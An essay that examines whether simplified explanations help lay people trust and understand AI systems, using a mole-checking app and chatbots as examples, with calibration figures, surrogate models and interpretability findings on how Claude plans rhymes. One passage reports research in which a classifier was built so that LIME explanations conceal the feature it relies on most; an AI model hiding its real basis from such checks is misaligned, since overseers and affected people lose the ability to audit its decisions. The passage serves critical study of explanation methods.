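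Ferrario and Loi conclude that explanations do not contribute to a user's justified trust in the system itself. An explanation doesn't make an algorithm more accurate, and people can establish its accuracy by testing, without any explanation. Ferrario and Loi think it would be unjustified to prefer an explainable model tested on a little data to an opaque one that had succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases. A physician who uses explanations to look for errors is also monitoring the system, which is the opposite of trust as they define it. As an example of overtrust, they describe a physician who stops checking because the system now displays summary statistics about its training data. The skin app's help page, with its one sentence about labelled photographs, could easily have the same effect.

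Ferrario and Loi see a role for explanation when a patient trusts a doctor and an AI system together. Suppose a dermatologist disagrees with a generally more accurate AI system about a skin lesion. She looks at an image highlighting the areas that most influenced the system's output, sees that they are far from the lesion, and follows her own judgement. If explanations help doctors catch errors in this way, patients have more reason to trust the pair, because the doctor does not fully trust the system. Ferrario and Loi add that there is little test data on individual doctors working with particular systems, so patients may have to treat explainability as a rough sign of reliability. They do not claim to have shown that explanations help doctors catch errors, which is an empirical question. This reason for trust also does not apply to the woman with the phone app, who has no dermatologist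 to check its output.

A related objection applies once people trust a system. Users must examine an explanation critically to benefit from it, but trusting a system, in Nguyen's sense, means putting aside questions about it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* argues that organisations that demand both are asking their staff to hold incompatible attitudes to the same system. One of the remedies it suggests is to divide the work, so that some people trust the system and others scrutinise it.

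The conflict is worst for explanations of individual decisions, because a user would have to examine each one. A lay explanation describes the whole system, so a patient can think about it once, decide when to trust the app, and then stop questioning it in those cases. Some difficulty remains, because a patient who read two years ago that the app does badly on dark skin has to remember this when she photographs her father's back, and an unquestioning attitude makes that less likely. The company could help by repeating the warning beside the result.

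### What a plain explanation adds to a record of performance

Deciding when to check a system's output is a matter of calibration, which researchers can measure in two ways. They can count how often people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They can also ask people how likely a given output is to be correct and compare the answers with whether it was.

The *Brier score* turns such answers into a single number. A patient who says the app's verdict has a probability *p* of being right gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it is right and *p*² if it is wrong. The Brier score is her average penalty, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 0.5 would score 0.25.

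Imagine that 100 people each photograph a mole. In 80 cases the mole resembles many of the training photographs, and the app is right about 95% of them. The other 20 are unfamiliar, perhaps because the skin is darker or the mole is of a rare type, and the app is right about only 60%. It therefore makes 4 errors in the familiar cases and 8 in the unfamiliar ones. That is 12 errors in all, or an overall accuracy of 88%. (An error here can be a missed melanoma or a false alarm.)

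A patient who knows only the overall accuracy would give every verdict a 0.88 probability of being correct. Her penalty is 0.12² for each of the 88 correct verdicts and 0.88² for each of the 12 errors, an average of 0.106. If she also learns which cases are familiar and how the app does on each kind, she can assign 0.95 to the familiar ones and 0.60 to the others, and her average penalty falls to 0.086. But suppose she reads on the help page that the app is "designed for unusual and difficult moles" and concludes that it is best at the cases where it is worst. If she therefore swaps the two probabilities, her average penalty rises to 0.209.

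| What the patient goes by | Her probability for familiar cases | Her probability for unfamiliar cases | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.106 |
| The two groups, correctly identified | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.086 |
| The two groups, swapped | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.209 |

The patient who always says 0.88 is perfectly calibrated in one sense, since 88% of the verdicts are right. But she is as confident about the verdicts most likely to be wrong as about the rest, which is a serious shortcoming when she has to decide whether to see a doctor. Suppose the 100 people can make only 20 doctor's appointments between them, and the doctor is always right. They can expect to catch 2.4 of the 12 errors if they pick the 20 cases at random, but they catch 8 if they pick the unfamiliar cases.

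The misleading explanation would make people worry about the familiar cases. If all 80 people with familiar cases went to the doctor, they would catch only 4 errors, and the other 8 people with wrong verdicts would go home especially ready to believe them. The misleading explanation also worsens the Brier score about five times as much as the correct one improves it. With these numbers, a patient who must either accept the explanation completely or ignore it should accept it only if she is at least 84% sure it has the groups the right way round. She could lose less by moving her estimates only part of the way. Either way, a plain explanation must itself be quite trustworthy before it is worth using.

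Someone who agrees with Baron will reply that the patient didn't need the explanation, because the company could publish the app's accuracy for each group. A patient who read "95% on common moles, 60% on rare ones" would get the same improvement without knowing anything about training. This reply is correct for groups that the company has tested. The figures are even better than the explanation, because a patient told that "it finds look-alikes" can infer at most that the app is less reliable on unfamiliar moles, not whether it gets 60% or 90% of them right. Buijsman reports a similar argument by Maya Krishnan about discrimination, that auditors can find bias in the pattern of a system's results without an explanation of the model.

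But someone has to choose the groups, because the company could divide its test photographs by skin colour, body part, phone model, lighting, the patient's age or the day of the week, and it cannot report accuracy for every combination. People who know that the app learned from a particular collection of photographs have a reason to ask about skin colour and lighting, but not about the day of the week.

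Patients also bring cases that nobody has tested. Say the woman's mole sits in the middle of a tattoo, and the company has no figures for tattooed skin. She cannot tell from the 88% whether it applies to her. If she has read that the app compares new pictures with what it learned from old ones, and that the old ones showed no tattoos, she has a good reason to see a doctor. The owner of the alien device would be in the same position if she developed a nut allergy. Years of delicious recipes would be no evidence that the device will now leave out the nuts, and since nobody understands it, she could only guess. (Kästner and Crook argue along these lines for mechanistic explanations.)

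A defender of Baron could recommend trusting the app only in the kinds of case that somebody has tested. But every case is new in some respect. Nobody has tested the app on this woman's left forearm on a Tuesday, for example, and she rightly ignores that. To follow the rule, she needs some idea of which differences matter, and a rough account of how the app works is one way to get it. The track record then supports trust in cases like those already tested, and the explanation helps her decide which cases those are.

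A plain explanation of how a mole-checking app was trained helps a patient only up to a point, because people and neural networks may not respond to the same similarities between pictures. A tattoo in her picture might make no difference, while a ruler beside an ordinary mole might cause an error. The explanation is therefore a better reason for caution than for confidence. Worrying needlessly about the tattoo leads to an unnecessary appointment, but wrongly assuming that her mole looks like those in the training set could mean missing a melanoma. Being told that the app "was trained on pictures like yours" should not raise her confidence much unless she also gets test results for such pictures.

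### Reasons for explanation besides accuracy

So far, the test of an explanation has been whether it helps people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Buijsman thinks this test leaves out much of what explanations are for. He compares the view that accuracy is enough with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, under which a procedure such as a criminal trial is just if it leads to the right result often enough. Courts sometimes convict the innocent, but people accept their verdicts because the procedure mostly works and courts apply it consistently.

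Buijsman argues that even by this standard, the AI system's accuracy isn't what counts, because a person usually makes the final decision, and people often overrule systems that are right or follow systems that are wrong. Institutions also need to correct mistakes over time. If a bank used the wrong income figure, the applicant needs only to see the data to object, but she has to know the reasoning to argue against a bad conclusion drawn from the right figure. Buijsman accepts that this part of his case depends on results, so where an opaque system still leads to better decisions, there is no outcome-based reason to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain.

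His other reasons would hold even if explanations didn't improve outcomes. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to *informed self-advocacy*. They need to know the rules so they can plan their lives around them, and they need to know what happened to them so they can hold someone accountable. Seth Lazar adds that those who use AI systems to make decisions about people exercise power over them, and that in a democracy this power has to be open to challenge even when it is used well. Baron recognizes such reasons too. In the Philosopher's Zone interview, he imagines a citizen who receives a large debt notice from Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency, and is told only that the AI worked it out. He says an explanation should enable her to challenge the decision. He also suggests that a society that insisted on understanding its systems might be morally healthier, though less efficient.

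A plain, system-level explanation can meet some of these demands. Buijsman describes proposals under which organisations would publish what a system is for, how they turned that purpose into something measurable, how well the system performs, what biases it has, and how people can contest its results. Organisations could put all of this on a help page in ordinary words, without explaining the model's inner workings. Citizens could use this information to oppose the system as a whole, but not to show that it had got their own case wrong.

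Researchers cannot yet explain individual outputs of complex models well, so a strict demand for explanation would rule such models out of high-stakes decisions. Buijsman proposes a weaker requirement, that people be able to explain the final decision. They can do so even if an opaque system helped them, provided they can give their reasons without referring to its output. He therefore advises against systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, leaving people only to approve or reject it.

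This is close to a rival ideal, *justifiability*. An explanation in the usual sense describes how a result came about, whereas a justification gives good reasons for accepting it. Those reasons may differ from what produced the result. A dermatologist may justify removing a mole by pointing to its ragged edge and recent growth, although the app flagged it because of a ruler in the picture. The patient has been well served and her doctor can defend the decision, so an account of the app's internal workings would add little for her.

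Justifiability carries its own risk, because clever people can find respectable reasons for almost any result after the fact. If the dermatologist only noticed the ragged edge after seeing the app's warning, her reasons may be a rationalisation of the app's mistake. They are more convincing if she examined the mole first or was prepared to disagree. They are also weak evidence that the app will be right about the next patient, since an app that is right because of a ruler will be wrong when the ruler is missing.

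The woman at home gets the result "No sign of concern" with no reasons and nobody to supply them. Unless she sees a doctor, that result is in effect the final decision. By Buijsman's standard, her app should not be making that decision. An app that measured the mole, compared it with last month's photograph and sent both to a dermatologist could be just as opaque, but the dermatologist would make the decision and could explain it to her.

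## What a non-specialist can understand from a simplified account

The woman at home has to rely on what she understands from the help page, and she could memorize its one sentence and still understand very little. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez makes this point with an example from Henk de Regt. A student may know that the planet is warming because there is more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but she doesn't understand the warming until she can connect the gas to the heat, which takes some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

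### Three tests of understanding

Páez makes this idea more definite by asking what people can do with what they know. He draws on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who think that understanding something means being able to work out correctly what would happen if things were different. We can therefore test someone who has read an explanation of an AI system by asking her to predict what the system will do in a new case, and to say what would change a result. Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, wants users to recognise that an explanation has a limited scope, which suggests a third test, whether the reader can say where the explanation stops holding.

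An explanation can improve people's performance on one test of understanding but not on another. Páez describes an experiment in which Jasper van der Waa and colleagues gave people different explanations of a system's advice. Participants who received rules got better at identifying the factor behind a piece of advice, but no better at predicting the advice in new situations. Those who received only "what if" statements did no better on either task than people who had no explanation.

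To compare the skin app's lay explanation with a mechanistic account, suppose researchers examined the network's internals and found two important groups of neurons. One group responds to the boundary between dark and light areas and raises the score when the boundary is ragged. The other responds to evenly spaced lines, such as the marks on a ruler, and also raises the score.

| The patient's question | From the lay explanation | From the mechanistic account |
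|---|---|---|
| What will the app do if hairs cross the mole? | It may be less reliable, if few training photographs showed hairs. | The score will probably rise, because hairs make the boundary look ragged. |
| What would have changed my result? | A picture more like the malignant ones, in some unknown respect. | A more ragged edge, or a ruler beside the mole. |
| Where does the explanation stop holding? | No answer, unless the page describes the photographs. | Wherever neurons that nobody has traced affect the score. |
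| How often does the app miss a melanoma? | No answer, unless the page gives test results. | No answer. |

The mechanistic account gives better answers to the first two questions, and a patient could use those answers without knowing what a neuron is. But it covers only the network, not the cut-off, and a lower cut-off would also have changed her result.

How much understanding is enough also depends on the setting. De Regt points out that seventeenth-century scientists found mechanics intelligible only if bodies moved each other by contact, but Newton's success led scientists in the next century to accept forces that act at a distance. The patient only has to decide about an appointment, so she mainly needs to know when the app is likely to be wrong.

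### Whether a partly false account can give understanding

"It finds look-alikes" is not strictly true of the finished network. Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through a false account. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski defend the *factive* view that understanding must rest on truths, so someone who draws false "what if" conclusions does not understand. De Regt requires only that a theory be intelligible and consistent and agree with observation. Catherine Elgin thinks an account can be "true enough" for its purpose.

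Páez sides with de Regt and Elgin, partly because many "what if" claims can't be checked against the facts. That reason is weaker for software than for the climate, because the app's makers can test such a claim by painting the ruler out of a photograph and running the app again.

The two sides may be closer than they seem. Sullivan's example of a useful falsehood is the map of the London Underground, which straightens the tunnels and distorts their layout. A traveller who uses it to work out where to change trains will reach true conclusions, but if she uses it to judge the distance between two stations, she may take a train when she could have walked. A defender of the factive view can say that her understanding consists of the true conclusions, and an opponent can say that she reached them using a false map. Either way, she has to know which conclusions the map supports, and this is the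 third test.

Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an *idealization*. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks such distortions are less acceptable in explanations of opaque models. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. Her argument is about *surrogate models*, simpler models that people build to stand in for an opaque one. A surrogate will, she says, sometimes misdescribe what the original does, because if it matched completely, nobody would need the original. She concludes that in high-stakes cases people should replace opaque models with ones they can follow directly.

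Sullivan cites a measurement that supports Rudin's worry. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared several explanation methods with the opaque models they were meant to explain, and the best method agreed with its model in just under 85% of cases. If the app used a surrogate like that, about 15 in every 100 patients would read an explanation of a verdict the app had not given.

But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "Nearly all the training photographs showed pale skin" may be true even though it leaves out almost everything about the app. Rudin's argument works best against explanations that people use in place of the model. "It finds look-alikes" is one of these, because a patient will use it to predict what the app will do with her picture.

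The philosopher Will Fleisher replied to this kind of criticism in 2022 by comparing explanations of AI with idealized models in science. The standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas. The law treats gas particles as if they did not interact, although the particles of every real gas do.

How much this matters depends on the conditions. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 1 bar. Van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, gives a pressure less than half a per cent lower. For the same gas squeezed into half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 50 bar and van der Waals's equation gives 40.

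At low pressure, the false assumption does almost no harm. Sullivan explains that it even helps, because it shows physicists that interactions between particles make practically no difference at these pressures. Adding correction terms would make the equation more accurate, but it would be harder to see how little the interactions matter.

Fleisher thinks that LIME's explanations of single decisions can help people in the same way. As Sullivan summarises his view, LIME simplifies the model, identifies the features that made a difference, and focuses on one causal pattern among many. When LIME shows a rejected loan applicant that her high debt counted most, it leaves out many small influences, much as the gas law leaves out interactions between particles.

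Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what explanation methods such as LIME aim to do, but not that they succeed. Dylan Slack and colleagues designed a classifier so that LIME's explanations did not reveal the feature it relied on most. Physicists who use the gas law don't face this kind of deliberate deception, and they know at what pressures the law fails. A loan applicant has no comparable knowledge of when LIME fails.

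Fleisher's reply shows that the premise that explanations are wrong is not enough to support Rudin's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the errors in any particular explanation are harmless.

### Páez's case for toy models

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez (2024) recommends giving lay users a very simple surrogate of the whole system, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Developers look for a surrogate that gives roughly the same output as the opaque model for the same input. Páez compares these surrogates to the "toy models" of science, which are far too simple to describe their subject accurately but still teach people something about it.

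A toy model of the skin app might have three rules. If the mole is wider than six millimetres and has a ragged edge, the app gives a warning. It also gives a warning if the mole has three or more colours. Otherwise, it displays "No sign of concern". A patient could apply these rules to a new mole and see at once what would change the result. In Páez's view, understanding an opaque system means being able to use a model in this way and draw conclusions from it, and such understanding comes in degrees.

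Páez prefers such models to explanations of single decisions because those explanations are often fragile and imprecise. One research group built a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays and used a heat map to highlight the areas that most influenced its output. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues objected that even the hottest area contains both useful and useless information, so doctors may read their own expectations into it. Other researchers added the same constant to all of a model's input data. This did not affect the model's performance, but it caused several explanation methods to attribute the output to the wrong features.

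Toy models, however, suit a credit score much better than the skin app's photographs. Páez says that they work only when a system's input features mean something to people, as income and debt do. The skin app's inputs are numbers for the colours of individual dots, and a rule about a single dot would help nobody. To get useful rules, the developers would first have to measure width, raggedness and colour themselves, and those rules might then describe what dermatologists look for rather than what the network responds to.

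Even when a short list of rules uses suitable features, it can miss how those features work together. In *Annexe 3* of its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, recommends surrogates for diagnosing and improving models and for exposing bias, but cautions that they often miss complex interactions among features. For example, a ragged edge might raise the app's score for large moles but hardly affect it for small ones. The experiment by van der Waa and colleagues is another reason for caution, since rules did not help its participants predict new cases.

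One of Páez's own examples lends some support to Rudin. Benjamin Letham and colleagues, including Rudin, produced short lists of if-then rules for estimating the risk of stroke. According to Páez, the lists were about as complex as the scoring systems doctors already use, and predicted nearly as well as more complicated models trained on the same data. If a short list predicts that well, a hospital could use it and would have no opaque model to explain.

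### Sullivan's criteria for a good idealization

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To keep the calculations manageable, the model treated nitrogen from roads as travelling only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. The institute later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. Sullivan contrasts this model with the ideal gas law, which also contains falsehoods, so the Dutch model's problem cannot simply be that it contained one.

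One answer is Michael Strevens's account of *minimalist idealization*, which permits scientists to distort only details that make no difference to what they are explaining. For example, they could not distort the distance that road pollution travels when explaining how much pollution comes from roads, because that distance makes a large difference to the amount. Sullivan adopts Strevens's account as a working hypothesis for AI and builds a framework around it with five criteria: purpose, idealization practice, ideals, rules and user-facing explanation.

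An explanation's purpose has to suit the situation in which people will use it. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant mainly because she is a woman, but would have accepted her if she had less debt. "Pay off some of your debt" is useful advice if she wants to get a loan next time, but it hides discrimination if she wants to know why the bank rejected her. Sullivan accepts that a company may leave the main reason out of advice, as long as it makes clear that the advice doesn't explain the decision. She also warns that "trust" is too vague a purpose, because people sometimes trust a result only once they understand the reasoning, while patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand.

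An *idealization practice* is a method of simplifying, together with a justification for using it. One such practice, minimalism, is to identify the few factors that matter most. Another is to use several imperfect models side by side, as chemists do with two incompatible accounts of chemical bonds. Sullivan thinks engineers could combine several explanation methods in this way, but that lay users might find the result confusing.

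*Ideals* are the values behind a practice. For minimalist idealization, they are simplicity and the isolation of whatever makes a difference. *Rules* turn these ideals into tests that an explanation can pass or fail. Sullivan's "map" rule requires the simpler model used as an explanation to give the same output as the opaque model for every input. Her "elimination" rule requires the opaque model to reach the same decision after developers remove the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

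An explanation can do well on the first rule and badly on the second. Suppose the skin app's makers test their three-rule toy model on 1,000 photographs, 50 of which include a ruler. The toy model agrees with the app on 940 of the 950 photographs without a ruler but on only 10 of the 50 with one, so its overall agreement is 95%. The toy model treats rulers as irrelevant, which implies that painting them out should not change the app's verdict. If the verdict changes in 40 of those 50 photographs, the toy model has left out something that affects the verdict.

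Sullivan also considers a weaker version of these rules, under which an explanation passes if its probability of being right is above a chosen threshold. She thinks this may be enough for engineers looking for faults. But someone affected by a decision may want the actual reason rather than the most probable one.

The *user-facing explanation* is what people finally read. Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds mainly because its audience knows enough physics to recognize its idealizations. Most people who read explanations of AI lack the equivalent knowledge, so an explanation can pass every mathematical test and still fail because readers mistake its purpose or overlook its limits.

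Sullivan applies these criteria to LIME, a related method called SHAP, and counterfactual explanations, and finds a considerable risk of failure in all of them. Her verdict depends on the minimalist standard, and she leaves open whether explanations of AI need a different one. She thinks developers who announce a new kind of idealization would still have to justify it.

### An honest omission and a hidden failure

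Sullivan designed her criteria for technical methods, but they also work quite well for a help page. Suppose the company that makes the skin app tested it on 1,000 photographs of melanomas. The app flagged 950 of them, but only 12 of the 20 on dark skin. The company considers two versions of its explanation.

A candid account of an app that checks moles for melanoma might read: "The app learned from photographs that doctors had labelled, and it looks for moles like the cancerous ones. In our tests it flagged 95 of every 100 melanomas, but only 12 of the 20 on dark skin. If your skin is dark, do not rely on it." A reassuring account of the same app might read: "The app learned from thousands of photographs that doctors had labelled. In our tests it flagged 95 of every 100 melanomas."

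Every sentence in the reassuring version is true, while the candid version says the app "looks for moles like the cancerous ones", which is a simplification and not strictly true. If avoiding falsehood were all that mattered, the company should publish the reassuring version.

A patient reads the page to decide whether to see a doctor. An explanation with that *purpose* has to help her notice when the app may be wrong, and the candid version does. The reassuring version would suit a different purpose, such as persuading more people to use the app, but Sullivan's first criterion gives a reason to reject that purpose for a page about cancer.

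Both versions are simple and leave things out, but only one keeps the facts that make a difference. To apply the elimination rule to a help page, we can restore each omitted fact and ask whether it would give any patient reason to act differently. Knowing the number of layers in the network, or that the app does arithmetic rather than searching an album, would change nobody's decision. But a patient with dark skin who learned that the app had missed 8 of 20 melanomas on skin like hers would have an excellent reason to see a doctor.

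The candid version gives readers at least one situation in which they should not rely on the app, while readers of the reassuring version would have to think of one themselves. The reassuring version also encourages readers to apply the figure of 95 to everyone, although it comes almost entirely from people with pale skin.

The candid version can still leave a gap in a patient's understanding. She may assume that the app judges likeness as she does, and not realize that a ruler could matter. If the company knows about the ruler, leaving it out is the same kind of failure as leaving out dark skin. If nobody has discovered the problem yet, the company isn't deceiving anyone, but the gap is still there. Sullivan's criteria can help a company avoid deceiving its users, but they cannot reveal faults that nobody has looked for.

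Applying the criteria also requires knowledge that the patient lacks. The patient can't see what is wrong with the reassuring version without the results for dark skin, which the company left out. A patient who read only that version could find it satisfactory.

### When clarity ends the inquiry too early

Nguyen, who describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, explains why a non-specialist might stop inquiring after reading a simplified account. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), he distinguishes understanding from the feeling that usually accompanies it. Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. He suggests that they often rely on the feeling of clarity, so they keep thinking while they are confused and move on once the matter feels clear.

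This habit is useful as long as the feeling of understanding comes with actual understanding, but other people can produce the feeling without it. Someone who understands a subject finds it easier to sort new cases, see connections and explain the subject to others. A manipulator can offer ideas that give people the same sense of ease, and has an advantage over an honest teacher because the ideas don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which seem to explain every event, and the scores that institutions use to rank things. The Human Development Index, for instance, condenses a whole country's quality of life into one number.

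Such systems can do harm without anyone intending it. Nguyen compares them to a superb pastry shop, which is dangerous for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker only wants to make good pastries. Institutions often adopt simple scores for good reasons, such as managing large amounts of data, but the scores can still lead people to stop thinking too soon.

"It finds look-alikes" produces this sense of ease. The patient can picture the process, apply it to her own mole and explain it to her brother without knowing how dark skin or rulers affect the result. "It predicts the next word" is just as easy to repeat. The score of 95 in 100 adds to the appeal. The candid version is less satisfying because a reader may wonder how dark her skin has to be before the warning applies to her. A company that asked test readers only "Was this clear?" might therefore choose the reassuring version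 in good faith.

Nguyen presents his account as a plausible hypothesis that would explain various findings about echo chambers and statistics, but he does not test it on explanations of AI. Experiments are needed to find out whether those explanations give people an illusion of understanding. His account doesn't imply that the patient is lazy or gullible. She has to stop reading about the app at some point because she has a job, a family and many other things to decide.

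J. D. Trout is stricter, recommending that scientists ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by whether they lead to good predictions. Nguyen thinks that this advice may be right for science, where a community can work on a problem for generations, but that individuals cannot follow it when making everyday decisions. The patient, for example, has no collection of diagnosed moles on which to test her predictions about the app.

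The company does have such a collection. Before publishing a help page, it could show test readers photographs of moles on light and dark skin, some with a ruler, and ask which ones they would rely on the app to assess. If they were as willing to rely on it for dark skin as for light skin, the company would know that the page had failed, even if they had found it clear.

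## A test case: "it only predicts the next word"

Suppose the woman also describes her mole to a chatbot. It replies that a doctor should look at a mole that has grown within a month, but her brother tells her to ignore this because a chatbot "only predicts the next word". That is probably the best-known lay explanation of any AI system. A help page can make an app seem more trustworthy than it is, and the brother's explanation may do the opposite.

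### What is true in it and what is missing

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it might give "Neil" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other tokens. The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The well-known chatbots produce every reply this way.

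The first stage of training has the same form as the skin app's training. Developers run the model on a vast amount of human writing and penalise it for giving a low probability to the token that came next. The penalty is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token was "Neil" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11. If the model gave it 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. This stage lowers the average penalty and produces a *base model*.

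So far the brother is right, but developers then train the model further. They show it examples of instructions and good responses. They also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes whole replies, people or programs score them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. Suppose people on the internet answer six in ten questions about growing moles with "it's probably nothing". A good base model would give that reply a probability of about 0.6. If the raters prefer "see a doctor", later training might cut that to 0.02. The new figure is a much less accurate prediction of what people write, but the developers no longer want the model to predict that.

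The brother also leaves out what the model has learned. "Predicting the next word" names a task, and there may be many ways to do it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the models learn their own strategies during training, and that its developers don't understand how the models do most of what they do.

Producing one token at a time doesn't limit what a model can write, either. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first word, times that of the second word given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. So a program with exactly the right next-word probabilities for a mathematician's proofs would write proofs as good as hers. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer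 can compute efficiently. This proof doesn't establish what training on internet text will produce.

### Why Shanahan wants people to remember the training task

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, gives the best-known argument for emphasizing next-word prediction. Chatbots write so much like people that users start to attribute minds to them. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he points out that people say their phone "thinks" they are in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes it literally. With a chatbot, it is much easier to forget that "thinks" is a figure of speech.

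His remedy is to restate what we are asking. When we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer. The model does the same thing when it answers "the Shire" to the question of where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, even though that is a fact about a novel rather than the world. A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can check a map and correct himself if he is wrong, which a model on its own cannot do.

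Shanahan knew about the later training and thought it changed his account only a little. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. A base model asked to complete "Boris Frump is a" might produce a compliment or an obscenity. After training on raters' judgements, it might produce "well-known politician". In Shanahan's view, we are then asking which words are likely to follow *and* would please the raters.

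Knowing the training task can also help explain a model's mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues for studying language models through the task they were trained to do, and uses this approach mainly to find weaknesses. But it adds that the approach makes some abilities more impressive, such as when a next-word predictor can handle rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, even if it makes mistakes.

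Shanahan's 2022 paper already accepts that models can solve new reasoning problems, though unreliably, and he didn't claim that the training task limits what they can do. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he regrets some sentences that readers had taken as reductionist, and says he should have written that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. He also thinks it becomes more appropriate to talk of a system's beliefs as developers add cameras, web access or a robot body. His advice is good for its purpose, which is to stop people from assuming that a chatbot relates to the truth as a person does.

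### How a fact about training becomes a limit on ability

Many people take the explanation to mean that chatbots can't do much. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) calls the explanation "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely false as worded but mislead educated readers. She mainly criticizes an article in *The Atlantic* in which Tyler Austin Harper wrote that language models produce text by guessing which word is likely to come next, not by thinking.

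Piper argues first from how developers train chatbots. She installed the base model GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the sentence with invented details about a president who had resigned, rather than answering the question. Today's chatbots do answer it, and Piper concludes that almost all of their intelligent behaviour comes from the training that follows the base model.

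That goes too far. GPT-2 is a very weak model, as Piper admits, and Shanahan describes how software can get answers from a base model by presenting the question as part of a conversation with a knowledgeable assistant. A reader of Piper's essay objected that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information in a chatbot comes from the base model. The reader may be right about where the information comes from, but the shift can decide whether the woman with the mole reads "see a doctor" or "it's probably nothing", so an explanation meant for her should mention the later training.

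Piper also argues from what the systems do. Claude was editing the code of a video game for her while she worked on her article. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, identified the fault and fixed it. This is one user's experience, and the reader who objected had found Claude no faster than programming by hand. Still, one success is enough to refute a claim that such systems *cannot* do something.

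In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that chatbots are built on next-token prediction but denies that this makes their thinking less real than ours. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet someone doing algebra isn't thinking about having children. According to a theory called *predictive coding*, the brain also learns by predicting what it will sense next. If that is right, learning by prediction can't rule out thought, because people think.

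Alexander's best evidence concerns a task that is itself next-token prediction. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that it represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by something like rotating the curve. Nobody could have worked this out from the description "it predicts the next word".

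The evolution analogy shows that we can't infer what a system lacks from the goal that shaped it, but not that a chatbot thinks. Alexander calls the likeness between predicting tokens and predicting sensations close but not exact, and he allows that differences in what brains and models predict may turn out to matter.

Philosophers had made a similar case before these essays. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accept that engineers build and train the models through next-token prediction, but think "just" understates what the models do. They argue that no user would be satisfied with just any next token. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call it a fallacy to argue that a language model can't be a good model of some mental capacity because it merely performs calculations or predicts tokens. They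 think many such disputes depend partly on evidence about what happens inside the model.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) provides some of that evidence. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models, the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has "to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that it had improvised the line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

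A single neuron in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a more readable network to imitate part of the original. The new network has 30 million features like those in Anthropic's 2023 study, including some for particular words and rhymes. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model had written any of the second line.

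This was only a hypothesis about Claude, because the trace came from the imitation. To test it, the researchers changed the activity inside the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a line that led naturally to "habit". They could also make the line end with "green" by suppressing both rhymes and adding a feature from another poem, but only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words, including "like", which sets up the comparison. In 70% of cases across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with a word the researchers had injected.

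Planning here means that the model represents a later word early on, and that this representation influences the words before it. It doesn't require a conscious intention. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* (2025) presented the discovery as contrary to the view that models are only sophisticated autocomplete. Yet the model still produced the line one token at a time, and the planning was part of how it computed each token. The result contradicts the claim that the model cannot plan, but is consistent with the claim that it predicts the next word.

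The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, and their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private.

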